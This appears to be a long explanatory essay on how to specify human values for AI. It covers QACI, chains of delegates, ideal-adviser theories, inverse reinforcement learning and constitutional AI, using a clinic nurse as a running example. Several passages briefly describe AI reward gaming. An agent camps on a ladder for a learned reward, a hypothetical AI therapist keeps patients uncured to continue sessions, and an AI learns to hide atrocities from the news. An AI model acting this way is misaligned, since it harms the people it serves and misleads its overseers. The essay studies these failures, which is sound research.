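To define this, Leake and Persson start with all the universes that a quantum computer could generate, and give more weight to those with simpler starting conditions. The formula searches these universes for the known block. It considers pairs of programs in which the first splits the state of the world into the block and everything else, and the second puts the two back together. The second program can then insert a new question of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions" padded with zeros. The imagined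 world runs forward until the person has stored an answer. The formula reads that answer as mathematics that scores each of the AI's possible actions, and the AI tries to choose the highest-scoring one.

One interval may be too short for difficult questions. But the person can use mathematics in their answer to put new questions to other copies of the interval, and so build a long process of reflection out of many short intervals.

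A file is easier to locate than a person because it can be made unique. A random block of 1,000 bits has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of appearing by accident in a given place. With 2⁴⁰⁰ places to look, the chance of an accidental copy is at most 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰. But someone who wanted to control the AI could deliberately create the same block elsewhere and wait for the formula to match it. Leake and Persson therefore favour matches that are close in time to other data they have already located. They also favour short, fast programs and replacements that leave the world's past unchanged.

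The answer also needs protection, because a complicated enough search program might generate an answer itself instead of finding one. Leake and Persson require a signature on each answer that people can compute but that neither the AI nor the search programs have the computing resources to produce. They also include very large blocks of reference data, perhaps Wikipedia and the AI's own code, to help the AI work out which universe it is in.

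Almost all of this mathematics concerns physics and location. QACI's developers think "make as much diamond as possible" is harder to specify than human values, though alignment researchers often use it as an example of a goal that seems simpler. They reason that a designer would have to define diamond in a way that survives every change in the AI's understanding of physics. QACI only has to locate data that a person affects. If the people inside the interval wanted diamonds above all else, QACI would maximise diamonds. By the substitution test, the person therefore supplies nearly everything that distinguishes a good future from a bad one. Even the word "good" in the first question adds very little value content from the designers, since a person reads it and decides what it means.

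Leake and Persson still make some evaluative choices. When the formula finds several possible locations for the block, it has to combine the resulting scores. They suggest an average, but also consider a bargaining rule that would give less influence to anyone who makes threats.

### A chain of delegates

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to get an AI to answer honestly about what it knows, revises Christiano's construction. He changed it for two reasons. First, an AI might be powerful enough to be dangerous but still unable to reason about a definition that involves an unlimited computer. Second, the person in the 2012 version was in a situation unlike any that real people face, and might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. The new version relies on people who could really exist, living under an AI's protection.

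In the clinic's version, the nurse compares the people she might become by tomorrow, depending on what the AI does today. She asks the AI what would happen to each one over the next 24 hours and picks the one she most wants to make decisions for her. If one missed a meal, for example, she would probably pick another. The nurse she picks chooses a delegate in the same way, and so on. A delegate can also choose somebody wiser, or even a machine. The AI predicts this long chain of choices and picks the action today that the final delegate would like best.

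The AI can expect people in the far future to be unhappy if they have no power or resources, whatever else they come to want, so it doesn't have to predict what this distant person will believe. It can keep people safe and acquire influence for them to use later. This assumes that keeping people safe in the meantime is fairly easy, and that people are content with an AI that mostly waits for them to work out what they want.

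Small errors could still accumulate. Suppose each daily choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the chain off course, and nobody later corrects the mistake. After 50 years, or about 18,260 choices, the chance that the chain is still on course is 0.9999¹⁸²⁶⁰, or about 16%. *Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this sort of risk because people already take it in ordinary life, where they choose every day what kind of person they will be tomorrow. The comparison is reasonable, although mistakes in this chain would determine the goals of a powerful machine, and most people's mistakes don't.

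Manipulation is harder to deal with, because each step may look harmless. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement, and a person who sees it decides five years later to devote her life to making them. She can't identify anything that went wrong, but beforehand she would have been indifferent between seeing that advertisement and many others. If there were 1,000, the versions of her who saw the other 999 would mostly think that a world full of paperclips was a bad outcome. The proposal is to average over all these versions, so that one strange conclusion has little effect. This works only if manipulation is rare among the futures that look equally good to her, and it would fail if the same marketer had designed all 1,000 advertisements.

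A delegate may also have a personal reason to hide a mistake. If she reports that the AI made a bad decision long ago, the AI may choose a different future, in which she never exists. Christiano has said it isn't clear how to handle this.

The three constructions fill in the missing details differently:

| Construction | How it finds the person | Improved conditions | When deliberation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
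| Christiano's 2012 version | The shortest program that fits a record of inputs and outputs | Unlimited computing power in a hypothetical environment | When the simulated person settles on an answer |
| QACI | A known block of data in a model of physics | As many further intervals as the person sets up | When the answer gives a score to each action |
| Chain of delegates | The AI's own predictions about possible people, with honest answers about them | Whatever each delegate prefers for the next day | After a long time, which the designers have to fix |

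### Whether it is enough to point

*The formal goal is a pointer* argues that designers don't need to describe human values, because a superintelligent AI will understand them better than we do, whether or not it cares about them. Designers instead need a goal that "strongly" points to those values. People often object that no computer could carry out the calculation in QACI. The paper replies that none has to, because the AI will find a faster way to work out what the goal requires.

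This is a good answer to the complaint about computing power, but all the difficulty remains in the word "strongly". If the formula identifies an impostor, or a person whose reflection goes wrong, the AI's excellent knowledge of human values won't correct the mistake. The essay acknowledges this in its account of failure, where the AI notices that people tried to point to their values and missed, but still maximises what they actually pointed to.

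In a critical reply to the essay, Wei Dai asks whom the formula should point to. His examples are Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded a cryptocurrency exchange and defrauded its customers. They may have had good underlying values and would have avoided disaster with more intelligence and time to think, or reflection might have led them to terrible conclusions. A method that points to one person needs some way to tell these cases apart.

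The essayist is 60% confident that nearly everyone, including both of these men, would reach almost the same values if they were rational enough. If that is wrong, the essayist agrees that the choice of person is a huge problem, but is reassured that the likely candidates are alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. Wei Dai answers that people could also have called Bankman-Fried altruistic before his fraud came to light.

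Choosing which person to point to, and on which day of their life, takes little information. Picking one person from a numbered list of 8 billion takes about 33 bits, and picking one day from 60 years of adult life takes about 14 more. These 47 bits are fewer than the 80 in the nurse's ten weights. The choice hardly matters if people would reach the same conclusions after reflection, but if they wouldn't, it may determine what happens to everyone.

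Wei Dai wouldn't trust an AI to maximise even his own extrapolated values. He suspects that values depend on circumstances, so a person may want different things in a normal society than they would if they controlled the universe. Some people might also never really begin to reflect. He gives the example of a believer who thinks it is very important to stay faithful to God and would use a superintelligent assistant to protect that faith. A question in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* raises a similar worry about people whose social surroundings reward them for freezing their moral views.

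Wei Dai would rather point to a social process that most people have good reason to trust, with better rules for discussion than we have now. At the clinic, this might mean a panel of nurses, patients and pharmacists who have to answer one another's objections. The specification would then depend less on any one person, but somebody would still have to choose the panel's members and rules.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

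Philosophers proposed definitions like these long before anyone considered giving them to a machine. In 1952 Roderick Firth suggested that moral judgements are about what an ideal observer would approve of. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly and is impartial. In the 1980s Peter Railton and David Lewis developed related accounts that start from actual people. For Railton, what is good for someone is roughly what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. Lewis defined values as what we would be disposed to value if we could imagine the options as fully as possible.

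Railton's wording points to what an informed person would want for her actual self. A nurse who had memorised every drug interaction would not need a reference book, but she would want her actual, forgetful self to keep one on the desk. A specification that pointed only to what the informed nurse wants for herself would wrongly leave out the book.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that such an adviser may have no authority over the person she advises. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, an adviser who fully understands how a tactless person's remarks hurt her friends must be able to empathise with them. The tactless person may have no empathy, so the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to her. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers a related argument of Rosati's by saying that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her. If the tactless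 person wishes she were kinder, the adviser's opinion connects with something she cares about.

Rosati also doubts that one adviser could compare very different lives. Unlike a choice between peach and licorice ice cream, which leaves your personality as it was, a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined indifference changes what you are able to appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might no longer have a stable personality on which to base a preference.

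Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) had raised a similar problem, which the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs. If the adviser experiences the possible lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she sees the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may give conflicting judgements at different times, and someone then needs a rule for combining them.

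These arguments suggest that whoever designs the adviser is already choosing between values. An adviser with a great capacity for empathy, for example, will probably favour the sympathetic life. *a test for those who propose to "extract" or "extrapolate" our preferences* makes the general objection that extrapolation is itself "conditional upon a value system". *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* applies this objection to Christiano's simulated brain, using the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a designer might leave hunger out. But being hungry may also help make people care about others who suffer. The designer has to decide which matters more, although the decision looks like a technical detail of the simulation.

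David Enoch goes further and asks why anyone who thinks that desires create value should idealise them at all. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if the nurse's approval is what makes a draft good, the clinic has no reason to wait until she is rested. If it does wait, it seems to believe that some drafts are better whatever she thinks of them.

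Sobel himself gave the best reply in 2009. He argued that better information lets a person respond to what an option would be like, instead of to a mistaken picture of it. He compared this to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They don't need to believe that any flavour is objectively the best, and they can run the test blind so that nobody can steer the result.

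Similarly, before the nurse judges a draft, the clinic could show her the patient's record, the known drug interactions, and what happened to earlier patients who received similar replies. The clinic can do this without assuming that blunt replies are good or bad. But it would still have to decide whether to ask a nurse or a patient, and how long to let that person think, and a blind test can't settle those questions.

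Some of the older objections lose their force if the adviser doesn't have to be perfect. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if the adviser has full information, meaning everything there is to know about the options, and not if the adviser knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism* argues that Sobel's 1994 objection depends on an adviser who never makes a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other method. One of its readers adds that if equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, the two lives may be incomparable.

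The clinic can also test how much the conditions matter by having the nurse judge the same 100 drafts after ten minutes with the records and again after two hours, or before and after lunch. If 98 verdicts stay the same, the choice between those conditions matters little for most drafts. If 40 change, someone at the clinic has to decide which set of verdicts to use.

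## Inferring values from what people do

In the morning, the nurse rejects a curt draft telling the dizzy patient to keep taking her tablets. At the end of her twelve-hour shift, she approves a draft with almost the same wording. The assistant could record every verdict she ever gives without learning why these two differ. She may have been too tired to ask for something kinder, in which case the assistant should soften evening drafts before she sees them. Or she may think that patients prefer a short answer late in the day, in which case the assistant should leave those drafts alone.

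A pointer to the nurse is therefore incomplete without a reading rule for inferring her values from her behaviour. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain what a person does. Economists developed a similar technique separately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two and note that both assume people act to maximise their expected reward. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Assuming that people maximise expected reward is fairly safe there, since most travellers are competent at getting where they want to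 go.

A clinic that only wanted to imitate the nurse could skip this step. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferred preferences don't have to be the true ones if they are only used to help a machine copy someone. The clinic needs the nurse's true preferences if it wants the assistant to do better than she does when tired, or to handle messages unlike any she has seen.

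### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward *R* is what she wants. The planner *p* is everything that turns those wants into actions, including her skill, her habits and her biases. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The machine has to infer *p* and *R* from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows π perfectly, so it can't learn anything more by watching her.

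The equation has far too many solutions. Any reward at all will fit, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces π anyway. Here are five accounts of the nurse, who rejects curt drafts in the morning and approves them in the evening:

| Account | What she values | How she chooses | What an assistant serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | Kind replies at any hour | Well in the morning, carelessly in the evening | Soften the evening drafts |
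| Fully rational | Rejecting curt drafts in the morning and approving them in the evening | Always takes the action that scores highest | Send curt drafts in the evening only |
| Fully anti-rational | The reverse of what she does | Always takes the action that scores lowest | Send curt drafts in the morning only |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed pattern, whatever she values | Anything |
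| Tired, with both parts reversed | Unkind replies at any hour | Reverses her values, then chooses as the tired nurse would | Make every draft harsher |

All five predict the same verdicts. In the fully rational account, the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, so she gets the highest possible reward by definition. The anti-rational account negates both that reward and the planner.

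The wrong choice could lead to a very large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever a machine does, there is some possible reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause. Without assumptions about the planner, the nurse's record cannot rule out that reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

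When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine won't find the right planner and reward by doing the same, that is, by choosing the pair with the shortest description length.

The first step is to prove that the absurd accounts are among the simplest. Suppose the shortest pair that fits the nurse's behaviour takes 100,000 bits. A short program can run the planner on the reward to get π. A few more lines then turn π into the indifferent account, which says that she values nothing and would do π whatever she valued. If these extra lines take 300 bits in total, the indifferent account takes at most 100,300. The same construction works for the fully rational and fully anti-rational accounts. Reversing both parts of any account takes only two minus signs, so the account in which the nurse loves kindness is almost the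 same length as the one in which she hates it.

The second step is a conjecture that the account people would call reasonable is longer. It would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the nurse would have to include how much worse she chooses after ten hours than after eight, and whether a difficult telephone call makes a difference. People's views of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so anyone who picks one view adds information that isn't in the nurse's behaviour. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a very long time for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes, and haven't found one.

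This second step is much weaker. A long description of the nurse's biases doesn't show that a shorter description of her behaviour exists. Perhaps her verdicts come from a lasting concern for patients and a brain that gets tired, and the shortest program that reproduces them describes both. The same reasoning would apply to physics, because we could describe the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a single law that lists everything that happens. Few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature.

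But the proof causes a problem even if the reasonable account is as short as any other. Its reversed version is only a few bits longer or shorter, and which is shorter depends on the programming language. The shortest program for her behaviour also may not divide into a planner and a reward, in which case someone has to decide which parts the assistant should serve and which it should improve on.

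The proof is about description length, which engineers don't use directly. They use regularisation, which penalises models for being too complicated. In his introduction to a repost of the essay where Armstrong first made the argument, Rohin Shah writes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, although he thinks it suggests that regularisation would fail too.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone has to supply "normative assumptions", which are claims about what a person values or how she makes mistakes. Nobody could deduce these claims from observing her. One such assumption is "The nurse judges worse when she is tired." If she works at a steady pace, she gives a sixth of her verdicts in the last two hours of her shift, so this one sentence changes how the assistant interprets a sixth of its data.

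The nurse may still have values, and a machine may still be able to learn them. Designers may not have to write out every assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal ones would let a machine infer the rest from enough data.

### Where the assumptions could come from

One reader of the reposted essay describes picking up a knife and making a sandwich. This example seems enough to reject the anti-rational account, which implies that the reader would have preferred to be stabbed. Armstrong replies that any single reward is easy to reject, but a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thinks adding examples until only the right reward is left amounts to writing that reward by hand.

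The reader answers that each example rejects a large class of rewards, which is a fair point. If each assumption halved the number of candidates and the nurse's behaviour gave no information, the 80 bits in her weights would take at least 80 assumptions. They would take fewer if her behaviour helped. The main difficulty is finding assumptions that are true. Even a safe-sounding one, such as that people are better than chance at getting what they want, could be false. Another reader asks what would happen if human actions were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine that relied on the assumption would conclude that people want that future.

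People understand each other's behavior every day. A colleague who saw the nurse's two verdicts would probably guess that she was tired, and most other colleagues would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. If so, the clinic could get those assumptions from people too.

In the optimistic case described in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), designers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases. The labels contain little information, but they let the machine make sense of psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction, which contain a great deal. In the pessimistic case, the three categories overlap too much for a few labels to separate them. For example, some moral judgements about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust, and Armstrong thinks the anchoring bias is formally very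 close to a preference in taste. The machine would then sort the labelled cases correctly but missort unfamiliar ones, however intelligent it was.

The same problem applies to what people write or say about themselves. Suppose the nurse says the next morning, "I was tired, and I should have rejected that draft." A machine could treat this as more behaviour and conclude only that she tends to say such things in the morning. Her statement is evidence about her values only if the machine assumes that she is sincere and knows herself fairly well. Whether a pretrained model already makes these assumptions is an empirical question.

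A reader of Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since a difference between the two may reveal a bias. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their choices than in their stated preferences. The clinic could ask the nurse to review her evening verdicts the next morning. If she reverses most of her approvals of curt drafts but few of her other verdicts, fatigue is a good explanation. This assumes that her values stay the same overnight and that the morning verdict is the better one. It also misses any bias she has at both times.

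Looking inside her brain might help, but someone would still have to interpret it. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives the example of an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a third button, then switches to a second. Even though we know the agent's entire program, we can't tell whether the outsider overrode its wishes, freed it from an obligation, or changed what gives it pleasure. A brain has much more structure than this, which may help. De Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies in which the brain seems to calculate expected value in a common currency of subjective value. If researchers could locate that calculation in the nurse's brain, they would have a good reason to reject the indifferent account, but they would still be assuming that this subjective value is what the assistant ought to serve.

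### What each kind of data can settle

Even if we know the planner, the reward may remain uncertain. Suppose the nurse is perfectly rational and writes the replies herself. A good reply is worth 10 to her, and a draft has no value until she sends it. An observer could instead say that she gets 6 for opening a draft and 4 for sending it, and loses 6 if she abandons it. Both accounts give her a total of 10 if she sends the reply and 0 if she abandons it, so she behaves the same under either.

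The 6 is an example of a potential, a number attached to a situation that someone gains on entering it and gives back on leaving. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to such potentials. These potentials can matter when circumstances change. Suppose the clinic can switch to new software that fails half the time when someone opens a draft, so each reply takes two attempts on average. An assistant that gets 6 for every attempt expects 6 × 2 + 4 = 16 per reply, compared with 10 on the old software, so it prefers the software that fails. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that observing a person in several environments reduces this kind of ambiguity.

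Comparisons between drafts leave a different ambiguity, because they depend only on differences in score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that preference data therefore generally do not determine a unique reward, unless we already know the reward of some reference action. The clinic could set the score of sending nothing to 0, if some comparisons include that option.

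*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each draft an average score and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine the level or scale of these numbers, but adding two yes-or-no judgements about each draft can. For example, the clinic could ask whether a draft is acceptable and whether it is excellent, and set those thresholds at scores of 0 and 1. A draft judged excellent 50% of the time then has an average score of 1. If it is also judged acceptable 84% of the time, its standard deviation is about 1, because about 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its average.

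Mistakes can also be informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for the whole set of rewards consistent with what people do, and cites work in which adding imperfect demonstrations made that set smaller. A trainee's rejected drafts might show the assistant what to avoid, if it knows a trainee wrote them.

A person may still be learning what she wants, like someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that what an observer can infer depends on how she learns. If they assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can identify the best option but can't reliably recover how good the others are. For example, if a nurse has learned to always choose the kind draft, her choices don't show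 whether the curt one is slightly worse or dangerous.

An observer can learn more by assuming that a person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often, with probabilities that follow a fixed formula (for two options, the Bradley-Terry formula). Her errors then show how far apart the options are in value, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that her choice frequencies are enough to recover the rewards. Their proof requires fixing the total of the rewards and assuming that the observer knows how random her choices are. Much of the extra information therefore comes from the assumption about how she chooses, which is correct only if people make mistakes in that pattern.

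### Errors in the model of the person

People don't follow that pattern exactly. Skalse and Abate observe that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Every practical rule for inferring preferences from behaviour is therefore partly wrong, and designers need to know how much harm the errors do.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the effect of irrational behaviour with the effect of misunderstanding it. In one simulation, a person can see only four steps ahead, so she walks to a small reward nearby and never notices a larger one further away. An observer who assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the irrational behaviour did.

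An observer can also be wrong about a person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she couldn't properly evaluate a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this wrongly infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot moves strongly towards the opposite reward. At the clinic, the nurse may approve a curt draft because the evening software shows her only one draft. If the assistant thinks she also saw a kinder one, it will wrongly infer that she prefers curt drafts.

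*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that small errors in a model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the inferred reward. For any model and any set of observed actions, the proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. Her behaviour is changed at exactly the actions the observer recorded. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

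More encouragingly, they also prove that if behaviour changes smoothly enough with the reward, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. This condition requires, for instance, that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. They describe a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

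Hong and colleagues also tested this by recording 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect flying would therefore misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the real players, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This is good evidence that better models help, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. The researchers also assume that only one reward fits the data, which leaves out the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

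Another way to reduce the mismatch is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can be led to express their preferences in the way an algorithm assumes. If the clinic trained its nurse to answer this way, the assistant would read her answers more accurately. But she might also begin to judge drafts by the standards in her training, which come from the designers.

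### Means and ends

Even a careful choice usually reflects both what a person wants and what she believes will happen next. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them more, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

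A common way to learn a reward is to show people short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues think people also count what they expect to happen after the clip ends. If both clips start in the same situation and last one step, the viewer chooses mainly by how promising the final situation looks, and the method records that promise as an immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each situation plus a constant, so the method treats every useful step as valuable in itself.

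They use an example with three situations to show how much harm this can do. In the waiting situation, the reward is 0 and the agent usually has to wait a long time before it can move on. In the preparation situation, the reward is -1. The goal gives a large reward and then returns the agent to waiting. If the goal's reward is 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average, a full cycle takes an average of 100 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.99 per step.

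Suppose the learned reward is correct except that preparation scores +5 instead of −1. A full cycle then yields 105 in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step, while staying in preparation forever yields 5 per step. The agent therefore stays in preparation and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of reward and long-term value has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

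A similar failure occurred in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high near the top. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute and then increase the time. An AI that learned to value these short successes might keep producing them and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would have no more sessions.

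At the clinic, the nurse may prefer drafts that ask the dizzy patient to send blood-pressure readings, because the readings help the doctor choose a better dose. An assistant that values the requests themselves would keep asking for readings after the dose is right.

Marklund and colleagues prove the severe result only for their three-situation example, and they say their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. A company would notice a therapist that never cured anyone, though it might then have to fix the next such problem separately. A reward for progress also doesn't cause trouble if the agent has to give back the preparation bonus when it moves on, as in potential-based reward shaping, because the agent then can't gain by staying.

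De Font-Reaulx suggests recording why a person values something as well as how much. He imagines Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. A machine that only assigns vaccination a high reward has no record of her reason, so it can't infer that she would also welcome other ways to avoid the flu. Similarly, the clinic could ask the nurse what the readings are for. Her answer would be short, and the assistant could tell from it when to stop.

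### Values that depend on the nurse's picture of the world

So far, the nurse and the assistant have described the world in the same terms. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* is about what happens when they don't. Many things people care about are latent variables, which people infer from what they see and hear instead of observing directly. The nurse wants her patients to trust the clinic, and she infers trust from a patient's tone, the questions he asks and whether he mentions embarrassing symptoms. The assistant's model may contain message lengths, missed appointments and complaints, but nothing that corresponds to trust.

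The assistant could show her records from several possible futures and ask her to rank them. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of different worlds, including some with a genocide in a distant country. The person ranks worlds low when mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice the genocide when the news doesn't show it. The AI learns to prefer worlds where the killing stays out of the news. In the same way, the clinic's assistant could learn to prevent complaints while patients quietly stopped believing what it told them.

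Asking the nurse to rank the assistant's actions instead would work only if she could predict their effects, and she may not understand the world well enough to do that. Someone who lived before modern biology, for example, could hardly have judged a proposal for genetic engineering.

This difficulty remains even if the nurse is perfectly rational. Her choices depend on her estimate of how much her patients trust the clinic, but she wants them to actually trust it. We also can't infer from her behaviour how much she cares about things her choices never affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet.

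If the assistant adopts her picture of the world, it adopts her mistakes as well, but if it keeps its own more accurate picture, the things she cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth's extreme case is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist. A reading rule therefore has to translate between the two pictures, and Wentworth regards this as the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

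The translation is sometimes possible. Wentworth points out that even an alien would probably recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict others. Trust may be similar. If it helps to predict which patients will report a worrying symptom, an assistant that predicts patients well may need something close to the same concept. But the nurse may also want her patients to "keep their strength up", and that phrase may not match anything in a good medical model. Someone would then have to decide whether she means appetite, muscle, mood or some mixture.

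## What a pretrained model adds to a thin signal

Suppose the nurse labels 500 pairs of drafts, all about blood-pressure tablets. The labels provide at most 500 bits. A breastfeeding woman then messages the assistant about some leftover antibiotics. The assistant tells her not to take them, asks about her symptoms and suggests a pharmacist who can see her today, although none of the labels mentioned antibiotics, babies or pharmacists.

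The assistant can do this because it started as a pretrained model, a program that learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text. Nurses, patients and writers of medical leaflets produced some of that text. To predict it well, the model had to learn the ways many different kinds of people answer a worried question. The nurse's labels may only have to select one of these learned patterns. If so, most of the value content in the reply came from people who never gave the assistant feedback.

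Suppose the model has learned 1,024 ways of answering patients, and each would take 100,000 bits to describe from scratch. Selecting one takes 10 bits. A program with no earlier training could use the same 10 bits to fill in only ten entries in its table of verdicts.

Noisy labels can also select a pattern. Suppose a careful clinician would pick the more cautious of two drafts 90% of the time and a hurried one 50% of the time, and the model starts with equal odds on the two. The nurse picks the cautious draft in nine pairs out of ten. Each of those choices multiplies the odds in favour of the careful clinician by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the remaining choice multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The odds end up at 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1. The assistant will now also handle chest pain as a careful clinician would, although no label mentioned it. (Real training gradually adjusts billions of numbers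 and doesn't keep a list of characters with odds, so this is a simplified picture.)

Labels can't distinguish between patterns that agree on every labelled pair. A careful clinician and a lawyer who fears lawsuits might pick the same drafts about tablets but answer a frightened patient very differently. If the model initially gives four-to-one odds in favour of the clinician, those odds will be the same after 10,000 such labels. Pretraining then determines which pattern the model follows, and the nurse may never find out that the labels left this open.

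### One principle instead of many

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) was an early test of how much a model can fill in. The researchers tested whether a model could learn to behave well from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They used constitutional AI, in which a model, instead of people, compares answers according to written principles.

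The feedback model was a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It received a question, two possible answers and a principle, and the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label. A reward model then learned to predict these labels. One set of principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with four principles for each. The general set expressed a single idea in nine ways, such as asking which answer someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

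In the cleanest comparison, Kundu and colleagues kept the questions and answers the same and changed only the principles. On some traits, the general principle produced a reward model almost as good as those from the specific principles. The general principle's model did worst on statements in which an AI insists on having its own identity, where it ranked the harmless answer higher nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That trait is only loosely connected to what is best for humanity.

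Another version used a more varied set of 97,706 questions. It was better at recognising ordinary harmful answers than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The test had 500 pairs of answers, and four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful answer in each pair.

Kundu and colleagues also trained reward models of five sizes on identical labels. The general principle worked well for the traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, and not in the one with 52 billion. This is close to a substitution test on the pretrained model, because the behaviour changed while the labels stayed the same. But larger models are also better at learning from labels, so the result doesn't show that pretraining had given the larger model more information about what is good for humanity. Even the smaller models learned to recognise ordinary harmfulness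 fairly well.

People supplied somewhat more than "a single principle". They also wrote 44 example questions about the five traits, which a model used to generate the rest. When the researchers trained an assistant using only the model-written labels, it became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Adding 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness solved this, and the resulting assistant was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with a longer list of principles.

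Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that the AI decides what the principle means. They expect its interpretation to depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that this bias may be hard to detect before anyone uses the system. If the clinic wrote "do what is best for the patient", the assistant might adopt whatever its training text most often says about how much bad news a patient should hear. Kundu and colleagues found that more specific principles gave them finer control over particular harms.

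### How little a model has to be told

More recent studies have measured how little information training can add. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model writes a long solution and learns only whether the final answer is right. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that each attempt provides about 1 bit, so a run with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters, while leaving the original model unchanged, worked as well as training the whole model.

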